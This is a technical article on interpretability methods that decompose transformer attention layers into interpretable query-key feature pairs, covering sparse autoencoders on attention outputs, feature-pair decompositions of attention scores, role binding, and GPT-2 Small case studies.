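# Sparse decompositions of attention layers into interpretable query-key feature pairs

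## How attention chooses a token, and what role binding means

Sparse decomposition of attention is a group of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a trained neural network performs. The methods apply to transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current large language models. A transformer handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and only its attention layers carry information from one token to another. For each token, an attention layer selects earlier tokens and copies something from them. Both steps consist of multiplications with large matrices, which nobody can read directly. Since 2024, researchers have tried to rewrite these multiplications as sums of small parts that a person can name.

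The selection step is the harder one to explain. Suppose a model reads where several people live and then answers a question about where one of them, Bob, lives. It has to pick the right city from the several in the text. Checking that it copied "Bangkok" is fairly easy, but checking that it did so *because* the text says Bob lives there requires much more elaborate methods.

### One attention head

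Inside the network, every token has a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer reads this vector through a linear map (a matrix multiplication) and adds its result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector at one token after one layer is an activation. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one.

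An attention layer contains several heads, which work side by side and add their outputs to the stream independently. Take one head and two tokens. The *source token* is the one the head reads from and the *destination token* is the one that receives the information. In a model that writes from left to right, the source never comes after the destination. Write $x_{dst}$ and $x_{src}$ for their activations. The head multiplies them by two learned matrices to get a query and a key, and the dot product of the two is the *attention score*:

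$$q = W_Q\,x_{dst}, \qquad k = W_K\,x_{src}, \qquad s(dst, src) = q^\top k$$

The head computes such a score for every candidate source token. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$A(dst, src) = \frac{\exp\big(s(dst, src)/\sqrt{d_{head}}\big)}{\sum_{src'} \exp\big(s(dst, src')/\sqrt{d_{head}}\big)}$$

Here $d_{head}$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, often 64 or 128. The weights make up the *attention pattern*. Because of the exponential, a token with a modestly higher score than another can get a much larger weight.

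What the head copies depends on two more matrices. Each source activation yields a value, $W_V x_{src}$. The head adds up the values according to the attention pattern and multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_O$:

$$out_{dst} = \sum_{src} A(dst, src)\; W_O W_V\, x_{src}$$

The four matrices act only in two products, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The score can then be written as $x_{dst}^\top W_{QK}\, x_{src}$. Elhage and colleagues call the query and key weights the *QK circuit*, which determines where the head attends, and the value and output weights the *OV circuit*, which determines what it copies. Both products are as wide as the residual stream, but their *rank*, the number of independent directions a matrix uses, is at most $d_{head}$, as Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) note for the QK product in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive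 Covariances*. A head can therefore compare two tokens along only a fairly small number of directions.

The split between the QK and OV circuits is exact, and it limits what the model can do. Once the weight on a source token is fixed, what the head copies depends only on the source. Elhage and colleagues found a resulting error in models with a single attention layer. If one head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The QK circuit links the source token "keep" to "in" and "at", and the OV circuit links it to "mind" and "bay", but nothing in the head links each preposition to its noun.

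Under the hypothesis of *attention superposition*, a behaviour is spread over several heads, each of which also takes part in other behaviours, so a single head may not be the natural unit of analysis.

### What a frozen attention pattern keeps and loses

Attention is awkward to analyse because the score multiplies two activations together and the softmax makes every weight depend on all the scores. To avoid both problems, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns inserted as constants. With a *frozen attention pattern*, the layer is a linear function of the source activations. In the attention-only models they studied, the final predictions also become linear in the input tokens.

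Freezing the attention pattern doesn't change the output on the text the pattern came from. It also lets us split the output at the destination exactly into one contribution per source token. If we divide a source activation into parts, its contribution splits the same way. This is why so much work on attention starts by freezing the pattern.

Freezing the attention pattern means that the weights no longer respond to the input. Suppose a text puts a hat in one box and some jam in another, then asks about the jam, and a head attends to the label of the jam's box. If the pattern is frozen and the question is changed to ask about the hat, the head still attends to the jam's box, because its weights are fixed from the earlier run. The analysis shows what information arrived and which token it came from, but not why the head attended to that token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing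 Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, encountered this problem in attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how parts of a model influence one another on a given text. They write that for many prompts the choice of token was the crux of the computation, and a graph without it was useless.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

To say why a head chose a token, one first needs a way to say what an activation contains. The single entries of the vector are little help, since most of them take part in many unrelated things. The usual working assumption is that the meaningful units are directions. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the idealised version as

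$$x = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_m v_m$$

Here $v_i$ is a unit vector in the direction of one *feature*, a readable property such as "this is a personal name", and $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. There may be more features than $x$ has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Superposition works because features are sparse, meaning most $a_i$ are zero on any given token, and because their directions are nearly at right angles to one another. The dot product of $x$ with $v_i$ is then roughly $a_i$, with little interference from the other features.

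Nobody hands the researcher the list of directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns one. Its encoder computes a strength for every feature in a large dictionary, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the features that are active:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i^\top x + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $e_i$ and $c_i$ are the encoder's weights and offset for feature $i$, and $b$ is a constant vector. The decoder vector $d_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. In the basic design, training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second pushes most strengths to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

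*L0* is the average number of features active at once. A lower L0 gives a shorter description of each activation but usually a worse reconstruction, so L0 and reconstruction quality should be judged together. The error, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it may contain something the model needs. A person or another model labels each feature separately, based on the texts where it is most active, and the label can be wrong or too broad.

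### From one score to a sum over feature pairs

Now put the two halves together. Suppose the destination activation is a sum of features $u_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and the source activation a sum of features $v_j$ with strengths $b_j$:

$$x_{dst} = \sum_i a_i u_i, \qquad x_{src} = \sum_j b_j v_j$$

Substitute both into the score. Because $W_{QK}$ acts linearly on each side, the product multiplies out term by term:

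$$s = \Big(\sum_i a_i u_i\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_j b_j v_j\Big) = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, \big(u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\big)$$

Each term is the amount that one *feature pair*, a query-side feature and a key-side feature, adds to the score when both are present. The bracket depends only on the model's weights and the dictionary, while the strengths $a_i$ and $b_j$ depend on the text. If either strength is zero, the term is zero. A single pair has rank one. The directions $u_i$ and $v_j$ need not point the same way, because the matrix between them can make the bracket positive for two quite different directions or negative for two similar ones.

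In a toy example, the residual stream has two dimensions, with one feature along each axis, so the entries of $W_{QK}$ are the pair strengths. The destination features are "a name should come next", with strength 2, and "the text is French", with strength 1. The source features are "personal name" and "French word". Source token A has them at strengths 1 and 0.5, and source token B has them at 0 and 3.

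| Feature pair (destination × source) | Pair strength in $W_{QK}$ | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| name should come next × personal name | 3 | 2 · 1 · 3 = 6 | 2 · 0 · 3 = 0 |
| name should come next × French word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| text is French × personal name | −1 | 1 · 1 · (−1) = −1 | 0 |
| text is French × French word | 2 | 1 · 0.5 · 2 = 1 | 1 · 3 · 2 = 6 |
| Attention score | | 6 | 6 |

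The scores are equal, so the head splits its attention evenly between A and B. It attends to them for unrelated reasons, which we can see from the feature pairs but not from the attention pattern. We can also predict from the pairs that setting "the text is French" to zero at the destination would leave A's score at 6 and reduce B's to 0. Ignoring the division by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, A's share of the attention would then rise from one half to about 99.8%.

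For real activations, an SAE leaves a constant $b$ and an error $\varepsilon$ on both the query and key sides, so the product has nine blocks of terms, only one of which consists purely of feature pairs. The nine blocks still add up to the score exactly, but how much of the score the feature-pair block covers has to be measured. Many models also normalise the activation before it enters the head, and many build position into the score by changing the query-key map with the distance between tokens. Kamath and colleagues point out that this positional effect lies outside what the residual stream contains.

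A more basic limit is that the identity explains scores, while the softmax makes the attention pattern depend only on the differences between them. Adding 10 to every source token's score leaves the pattern unchanged. A feature pair can therefore be the largest term in a score and still have no effect on which token the head attends to, if it contributes the same amount at every token. To explain why a head attended to token A, one must also look at what the pairs contribute at tokens B and C. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which lists the terms at every position but cannot automatically identify those that kept attention off the other tokens.

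### What role binding means

One text reads: "The hat is in box O. The jam is in box Z. Which box is the jam in?" The answer is Z. In a second text, the boxes are swapped: "The hat is in box Z. The jam is in box O. Which box is the jam in?" The answer is O. Both texts contain the same objects, labels and question. They differ only in which object is in which box.

*Role binding* is the information in a given text about which item fills which role. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) represent a text as a table with one row per group and one column per role, where each role is a set of possible fillers (here objects and box labels). The first text has the rows (hat, O) and (jam, Z), and the exchanged text has the rows (hat, Z) and (jam, O). Each column contains the same entries in both tables, but the rows pair them differently.

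The example is a shortened version of Lee and colleagues' prompts, which have nine object–box pairs. The box task comes from a 2023 test set by Kim and Schuster, in which objects also move between boxes. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use "binding" only for the static case and treat it as a prerequisite for tracking changes. Nothing moves in the two texts above, so they test only the static link.

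A sum of features represents such a link poorly. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. Adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same result whichever animal is on top. One remedy they discuss is to multiply the fillers by different matrices before adding them, $r = Ax + By$, so that "duck on top" and "duck underneath" become separate directions. An SAE trained on such vectors would probably find two features for each concept, one for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas leave open whether real networks work this way, but an attention layer does something similar. When a head at the token "Z" reads from "jam", it adds $W_{OV}\,x_{jam}$ to the activation at "Z", which can then hold the label in some directions and the jam in others. According to earlier studies that Gur-Arieh and colleagues review, models collect information about a whole group at the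 group's last token.

Something like this must happen if the model is to answer the question using a head that attends to the right label. The link exists only in this text, so it must be stored in the activations, whereas remembered facts can be stored in the weights, as *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) argues. An earlier layer must have written information about the link into either the source activation at the label or the destination activation after the question. Otherwise, no choice of $W_{QK}$ could make the score depend on where the jam is.

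Feng and Steinhardt also found that the trace can be separated from the items. Their texts say that Alice lives in the capital of one country and Bob in the capital of another, then ask which city each person lives in. By averaging over many contexts, they estimated the vector that distinguishes the first pair from the second regardless of the people and countries named. They then swapped these vectors between the two countries in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model and changed nothing else. Accuracy on the two questions fell from 0.99 and 1.00 to 0.00 and 0.03, as expected if the model now paired Alice with Bob's country. Swapping the vectors on the people as well restored accuracy to 0.97 and 0.99, and using random vectors instead had almost no effect. At least for two pairs in a simple template, the model represents who goes with what separately from the people and countries themselves,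 so a description that lists only people and countries would leave this information out.

The exchanged text is a useful but incomplete test. The jam comes second in both versions, so a head that always reads the last box label would get both answers right without using any information about the jam. Asking about the hat would reveal that shortcut, but not a head that identifies the hat as the first object and reads the first label, because the order of the pairs is itself a way to track them. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) uses another kind of control, in which the apple and Box E both occur in the text but "somewhere else" from each other. This removes the link between them, whereas the exchange links each object to a different box.

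We can ask the same three questions about the box text of any method that claims to explain an attention layer: what the layer moved, from which token, and why from that token. Here the layer moved the label Z, which the OV circuit explains. The attention pattern shows the source token directly, whether or not the pattern is frozen, although the nearby word "box" or the full stop may also carry the label. Explaining why attention went to that token requires the QK circuit. A feature pair such as "a question about a box" with "a box label" is not enough, because it fits O as well as Z. The explanation has to include something that favours Z in the first text and O in the second.

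## 2024: Sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs

Researchers first studied what an attention layer moves, because they could use SAEs, which they had already trained on the residual stream and on MLP layers (the layers between attention layers, which process each token separately). *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) applied SAEs to the outputs of attention layers. The experiments were mostly on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 100 million parameters, which is small by current standards, but the methods are still in use.

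### Tracing a feature to heads and source tokens

Write $z_h$ for head $h$'s weighted sum of values, before the output matrix acts on it. Kissane and colleagues place these vectors from all $H$ heads end to end and train one SAE to rebuild the result:

$$z = [z_1, z_2, \dots, z_H], \qquad z = b + \sum_i f_i(z)\, d_i + \varepsilon$$

One SAE covers the whole layer, so a single feature can draw on several heads, as attention superposition would require. Kissane and colleagues expect the same features before and after the output matrix because the matrix is linear. But before the matrix, each head still has its own block of entries in $z$, so researchers can examine which head a feature comes from.

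To answer that from the weights alone, they cut the decoder vector $d_i$ into one slice per head and compare the lengths of the slices. The *weight-based head attribution* of feature $i$ to head $h$ is

$$\frac{\lVert d_{i,h} \rVert}{\sum_{h'} \lVert d_{i,h'} \rVert}$$

The shares of all heads add up to one and don't depend on the text.

For a particular text they use *direct feature attribution*, which splits the feature's strength instead. Before the ReLU, and leaving out constants, the strength is the dot product of the encoder vector $e_i$ with $z$. That product is a sum over heads, and each head's part is a sum over source tokens:

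$$e_i^\top z = \sum_h e_{i,h}^\top z_h = \sum_{src} \sum_h A_h(dst, src)\; e_{i,h}^\top W_V^h\, x_{src}$$

Unlike the split by head, the split by source token requires the further assumption that the attention pattern is frozen, because $x_{src}$ also affects the weights $A_h$. Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.8 and token B a weight of 0.2, and that at full weight A's value would add 5 to the feature and B's would add 1. The contributions are then 4 and 0.2, for a total of 4.2. If we removed A from the text, B would get all of the attention and the feature would drop to 1, rather than to the 0.2 that B contributes under the frozen pattern.

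Kissane and colleagues also apply the split repeatedly, which they call *recursive direct feature attribution*. They start from an active attention feature and find the source token that contributed most to it. They break that token's residual stream into features with a second set of SAEs, and trace the most important of these back to the earlier layers that wrote it. If one of those is an attention layer, they break its output into features too and repeat the process. This requires freezing all the attention patterns and the scale factors the model uses to normalise its activations.

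One example is the text "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". The strongest feature in attention layer 10 at the last token gets 0.52 of its strength from "is", 0.31 from "friend" and only 0.11 from "Dave". One of the features at "is" traces back to a feature in attention layer 2 that is active on tokens right after "Dave", so some of the information about the name seems to reach the last token through "is". But the largest contribution to the feature at "is" comes from an MLP layer, and the recursion can't continue through it because MLPs aren't linear.

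### How good the reconstructions are

To find out how much the SAE loses, Kissane and colleagues put its reconstruction in place of the real activation and measure the model's prediction loss, $L$. They compare the damage with what happens when zeros replace the layer's output:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{SAE} - L_{original}}{L_{zero} - L_{original}}$$

Two authors also inspected 30 randomly chosen features from each SAE. They counted a feature as interpretable if they saw a clear pattern in its 20 strongest examples and in samples of weaker ones. The table shows 95% confidence intervals. GELU-2L is a small two-layer research model.

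| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| GPT-2 Small, 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small, 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
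| GPT-2 Small, 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| GPT-2 Small, 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small, 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small, 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
| GELU-2L, 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% | 65–94% |
| Gemma-2B, 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

With 30 features per layer, only large differences between layers are informative. The gap between layers 4 and 8 of GPT-2 Small is probably real, but the gap between layers 9 and 10 could easily be chance. The percentages also exclude *dead features*, which never became active on 100,000 inputs. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider zeros too harsh a baseline for the loss. A harsh baseline makes any reconstruction look better. They advise others to report the raw losses as well.

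The largest model tested was Gemma-2B, with two billion parameters. Its SAE uses more than four times as many features per token as any of the other SAEs and recovers a smaller share of the loss. It was trained with a different loss function and on a single layer, so the comparison is weak evidence about how the method scales.

### Three families of features

Kissane and colleagues found three kinds of features in all the models they studied. *Induction features* predict that a token will come next because it followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. *Local context features* stay active for a short stretch, for example until the end of a question. *High-level context features* stay active for most of a text on some subject, such as pets.

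One of the features examined in GELU-2L is an induction feature for "board". It is active when a token that was followed by "board" earlier in the text appears again, such as the second "black" in a text about a blackboard. In a sentence about fingernails on a "chalk", the feature stays off unless "chalkboard" has appeared before, even though the model assigns high probability to "board" as the next token. Head 1.6 (layer 1, head 6, both counted from zero) accounts for 94% of the variance in the feature's strength. When the feature is strongly active, nearly all of its strength comes from earlier "board" tokens.

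The SAE has many features like this one. Kissane and colleagues collected the 586 features with an attribution of at least 0.6 to head 1.6 and checked whether each was active on repeated pairs of tokens and inactive on the pair's first occurrence. 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 features with little connection to the head. The 586 candidates make up about 5% of the SAE's live features. If layers have one such feature for every word in the vocabulary, SAEs for large models will have to be very wide.

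The local context feature chosen for study is active in questions that begin with "Which" and makes a question mark more likely. Three heads each account for more than 10% of its variance, so training on all heads together captured parts of the feature that analyzing one head at a time would have missed. The pets feature relies mainly on one head, which copies from earlier words such as "dog".

In all three cases, direct feature attribution identifies what the layer moved and which tokens it came from, but not why the head attended to those tokens. The label "board is next by induction" does include a reason, which is that the current token matches the one before "board". The researchers inferred this from the texts and from what was already known about induction heads, because the decomposition has no term for the match.

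### Heads with several tasks

Kissane and colleagues also inspected the ten features with the highest attribution to each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. They found that all ten were closely related in only 14 heads, and conclude that about 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks.

The estimate depends on how strictly one defines a single task. Another eight heads had only one or two features that didn't fit, and counting them as single-task heads lowers the share with several tasks to about 85%. Kissane and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound, since ten features can easily miss a head's minor tasks. However, their annotator was strict about which features count as related. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 track the context, but the annotator recorded several tasks because the contexts differ, although tracking the context could count as one task.

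A test that did not use an SAE supported at least one of the interpretations based on SAE features. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits from earlier in a text and also completes web addresses. The researchers wrote texts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks.

They also used the features to study the old puzzle of why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. Many of the top features of head 5.1 needed at least two matching tokens, as in completing "A B C … A B" with "C". Head 5.5 didn't show this pattern. On random repeated tokens, head 5.1's average attention to the correct source token rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 once at least two tokens matched, while head 5.5's was already about 0.7 with one.

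The researchers then took real texts with a longer match and replaced the earlier matching tokens, so that only one still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's still averaged 0.43. The two heads differ in how they select a source token, which the QK circuit determines. The researchers got the idea from the output features but had to measure attention patterns to confirm it.

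### The indirect object task

The most detailed study is of *indirect object identification*, a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The model reads "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task and reports that GPT-2 Small gets 79.7% of such prompts right.

*Interpretability in the Wild* describes a circuit of heads for this task. At the second "John", induction heads and duplicate-token heads mark the name as a repeat and write a "positional signal" that points to its first occurrence. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) then carry this information to the last token, where it changes the queries of the name-mover heads. As a result, the name-mover heads attend less to John and more to Mary, and copy her name. It remained unclear whether the positional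 signal was, for instance, John's absolute position in the text or the distance between the two mentions.

Kissane and colleagues looked for it in the output of attention layer 5, which contains induction heads. They replaced the output at the second "John" with the SAE's features plus the error term, which changed nothing by itself, and then set one feature at a time to zero. They measured the effect on the *logit difference*, the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" as the next token. Hundreds of features were active at this position on at least one prompt, but only three of them reduced the average difference by more than 0.2 when set to zero. The same three stood out in a test of which features affect the S-inhibition heads through their values.

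All three are active on repeated tokens, and which of them matters depends on the order of the names:

| Text | First "John" | Important features in layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary went to the shop, John gave … | before "and" | 7515 and 27535 |
| Mary and John went to the shop, John gave … | after "and" | 44256 |

This led to the hypothesis that the positional signal is simply whether the repeated name came before or after "and". There were similar features in layers 3 and 6. The paper mislabels the one in layer 3, describing it as a feature for tokens that were followed by "and" or "or" earlier in the text. In its strongest examples, such as "and Flores", the conjunction comes before the token.

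The researchers then tested the hypothesis without the SAE. They ran the model on an altered text and inserted the resulting outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 into a run on the original text, at the second "John". In the first test, the altered texts had different random names, with filler added at the beginning and between the two mentions of the repeated name, which changed the names' absolute positions and the distance between them. The repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of the logit difference, where 0% is the result of replacing these outputs with zeros and 100% is the result of the original run.

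This result alone could also be explained by a signal such as "the first name in the text", because the order of the names stayed the same. In the second test, the researchers therefore changed only "and" to "alongside". This didn't change the order of the names, but the model kept only 43%. Other replacements gave between 29% (for "including") and 68% (for "plus").

The two tests together make a good case that the place of the name relative to "and" is the main part of the positional signal. The claim that it is the *whole* signal seems too strong to me<br>

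given how much the model keeps without "and". Some of the remaining 43% probably comes from the plain fact that the name is a repeat, which the swap leaves in place and zeros would remove. The high figure for "plus" also suggests that the model responds to words that join two names, and not only to "and" itself.

For role binding, the two texts in the table contain the same names and repeat the same one, yet different features matter at the second "John". The layer's output therefore carries a role marker that a list of the names in the text would not include. The marker also seems to be independent of who fills the role, since new random names made little difference. Feng and Steinhardt's swapped vectors were separable from people and countries in much the same way.

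The task is still a weaker test than the box text. The answer is "Mary" in both orders, so a model could get both right by avoiding whichever name occurs twice, without using the marker. In the box text, exchanging the hat and the jam changes the answer.

The SAEs also don't show how later heads use the marker to choose a token. The reconstructions in layers 1 to 6 preserve the logit difference on this task, but those in layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads, reduce it noticeably. In layers 9 to 11, which contain the name movers, they increase it while distorting the model's other predictions. Kissane and colleagues therefore could not trace the whole circuit. Better SAEs of the same kind would still describe only what each head writes. The paper lists the QK circuit among the things it leaves unexplained, although an appendix uses feature pairs to trace one path into a name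 mover's attention score.

### Later variants and public suites

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, trained an SAE on the outputs of individual heads for the narrower purpose of finding which heads take part in a task. They used ten texts, half of which had no correct answer because, for example, a third person gives the drink and either of the first two could receive it. For each head and text they kept only the index of the strongest feature, and they selected the heads whose indices occurred only in the solvable texts. On three known circuits this matched or beat earlier automatic methods in most comparisons, and it took seconds. But they averaged each head's output over all tokens before training, so the method can't identify a source token, let alone a role.

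SAEs on attention outputs have since become a standard part of public collections. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December, includes them for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. These SAEs are trained on the same activation that Kissane and colleagues used, the concatenated head outputs before the output matrix (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). Each layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features, with target L0 values of 10 and 100. No component of the suite models attention scores. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team says it has deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs but hopes others will find the suite useful.

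Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, includes SAEs trained on attention outputs, which had many more dead features than those trained on most other activations. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) attribute this to attention outputs effectively using only about 60% of the available dimensions, by their measure, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. An SAE initialised with random directions therefore has many features pointing where there is little to reconstruct. Wang and colleagues initialise the features inside the subspace that the activations occupy. Together with a different optimiser, this cut the share of dead features from 87% to under 1% in an SAE with a million features. The resulting SAEs still describe only the attention layer's output.

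In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to add the missing explanation of why a head attends to a token. They trained an SAE on each head of GPT-2 Small and looked for pairs of input features that activate an output feature. The key-side feature must promote the output feature through the value weights, and the query-side feature must raise the attention score for the key-side feature. For instance, the rule for one first-layer output feature is that it is active at "then" when "If" came earlier. About 100 such rules were enough to describe most features well, though the descriptions got worse in later layers.

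Their test was fairly easy, because it compared the strongest examples of a feature with texts where the feature was completely off. The rules also predict that a feature is active whenever *any* earlier token matches. In the box text, a rule about box labels would match O as well as Z. Friedman and colleagues also found rules in which a competing token draws attention away and suppresses the output feature. These rules come closer to explaining a choice between tokens, but they too would need a feature that records the link to pick out Z.

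## 2024: First decompositions of attention scores into feature pairs

SAEs on attention outputs contain no term for the match between a destination token and a source token, so finding one requires decomposing the attention score. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained new dictionaries for queries and keys and then learned which pairs of features matter. Two other groups avoided this training. One multiplied the features of existing SAEs through $W_{QK}$, and the other decomposed $W_{QK}$ with a standard linear algebra method. All three groups worked on GPT-2 Small.

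### Why two ordinary SAEs are not enough

Wynroe and Sharkey see two obstacles to the obvious approach of training one SAE on a layer's queries and another on its keys. First, the attention score is bilinear, meaning that it multiplies a query from the destination token by a key from the source token. Second, two separate lists of features would show what the queries and keys contain, but not which query features respond to which key features.

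The other obstacle is that much of the variation in queries and keys makes no difference after the softmax. Suppose a head's scaled scores for three tokens are 8, 0 and −5. If the lowest score rises to −1, that token's share of the attention stays below 0.02%. An SAE trained to reconstruct keys would use part of its dictionary to represent this difference. The residual stream also holds information that only later layers use, and some of it ends up in the queries and keys.

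### Training on the attention pattern

Wynroe and Sharkey therefore train their dictionaries to rebuild the attention pattern. They use two *transcoders*, which have the structure of an SAE but predict a different activation from the one they read. Both read the normalised residual stream. One predicts the queries of all heads in the layer and the other predicts the keys:

$$\hat q = b_Q + \sum_i f_i(x_{dst})\, d^Q_i, \qquad \hat k = b_K + \sum_j g_j(x_{src})\, d^K_j$$

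Here $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the strengths of the query features and key features. Write $A(q, k)$ for the attention pattern that follows from queries $q$ and keys $k$, and $D$ for the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Leaving out the relative weights of the terms, the training loss is

$$D\big[A(\hat q, \hat k), A(q, k)\big] + D\big[A(q, \hat k), A(q, k)\big] + D\big[A(\hat q, k), A(q, k)\big] + \lVert f \rVert_{0.5} + \lVert g \rVert_{0.5}$$

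The last two terms penalise active features. The exponent of 0.5 makes them penalise weak features more, relative to their strength, than a basic SAE does.

The terms that mix real and reconstructed vectors pair each reconstruction with the model's own keys or queries. Without them, the reconstructions could produce the right pattern without resembling the originals, because rotating all the reconstructed queries and keys in the same way doesn't change their dot products. These terms also steady early training. The authors told a reader that runs without them still converged, but more slowly and to a slightly worse result.

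### Masking the table of pairs

The two transcoders still don't tell us which features go together. For that, Wynroe and Sharkey multiply the decoder vectors of every query feature and every key feature, separately for each head $h$:

$$M_{ijh} = (d^Q_{i,h})^\top d^K_{j,h}$$

Each entry is the amount the pair would add to the head's score if both features had a strength of one. With 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads, the table has about 69 million entries.

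The largest entries can be misleading. Some features usually have activations much smaller or larger than one. Some pairs of features never occur in the same text, or never in the right order, since the source can't come after the destination. The model may place two unrelated directions close together because their features never occur together, which saves space without causing interference. A large entry would then have no effect on any real attention pattern.

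To find the entries that do have an effect, Wynroe and Sharkey train a mask with one number $m_{ijh}$ per entry, all starting at one. Leaving out a bias term, the score becomes

$$\hat s_h(dst, src) = \sum_i \sum_j f_i(x_{dst})\, \big(M_{ijh}\, m_{ijh}\big)\, g_j(x_{src})$$

The loss in this step is again the KL divergence from the model's real attention pattern, plus a penalty on the mask:

$$D\big[A(\hat s), A(q,k)\big] + \lVert m \rVert_{0.5}$$

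An entry is kept only if removing it would increase the error in the attention pattern by more than it reduces the penalty. Which pairs are kept therefore depends on the training texts. A pair that adds the same amount to the score of every source token can be removed because it has no effect on the attention pattern, so the method explains attention rather than just scores.

### What remained in GPT-2 Small

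Wynroe and Sharkey applied the method to layers 2, 6 and 10. Each transcoder had an average of 14 to 20 features active at once. The mask removed more than 99.9% of the 69 million entries, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000, but much of this reduction was easy because 80 to 95% of the features were dead.

| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Possible entries among live features, 12 heads |
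|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | about 905,000 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | about 482,000 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | about 1,510,000 |

Wynroe and Sharkey acknowledge this and say that the mask removes 80 to 90% of the entries between live features. The share calculated from their counts is a little higher, 89 to 98%, so the figures may come from different runs. Either way, tens of thousands of pairs per layer are too many for a person to read, though not many more than the features in an ordinary SAE.

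The dead features might mean that an attention layer uses only a small part of what the residual stream contains. The number of live features hardly changed with the dictionary size or the learning rate, which supports this reading. But Wynroe and Sharkey didn't use the usual techniques for reviving dead features and thought their transcoders were probably undertrained.

When they put the reconstructed patterns into the model, it kept almost all of its performance. This test is fairly lenient, because even replacing the patterns with zeros does little damage compared with removing other components. In a discussion with a reader, they also described a brief and probably poorly tuned attempt to train dictionaries to reconstruct the queries and keys themselves. These dictionaries needed about 16,000 features to produce comparably good patterns, which is some evidence that the softmax discards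 much of what queries and keys contain.

### Name pairs and a switch for the first token

To see whether the pairs made sense, Wynroe and Sharkey looked at two heads in layer 10 that earlier work on the indirect object task had identified. Head 10.0 copies names, while head 10.7 makes a name it attends to less likely as the next token. The same pair contributed most in both heads. Its key feature is active on names, and its query feature seems to be active on words that a name may follow, such as prepositions. The heads attend to names for the same reason but have opposite effects on the prediction, a difference that an analysis of the QK circuit alone can't reveal.

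Another query feature, active on titles that should come before a name, also attends to the "name" key feature. Head 10.0 responds more strongly to some of these query features than to others. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest this may explain why the model has so many name-mover heads, since moving names could be several tasks split across the heads.

In the indirect object task, the pair explains why the head attends to names rather than to "shop". However, the "name" feature is present on both John and Mary, so the pair would raise both their scores. Something else must raise Mary's score above John's, and Wynroe and Sharkey don't report a pair that does this.

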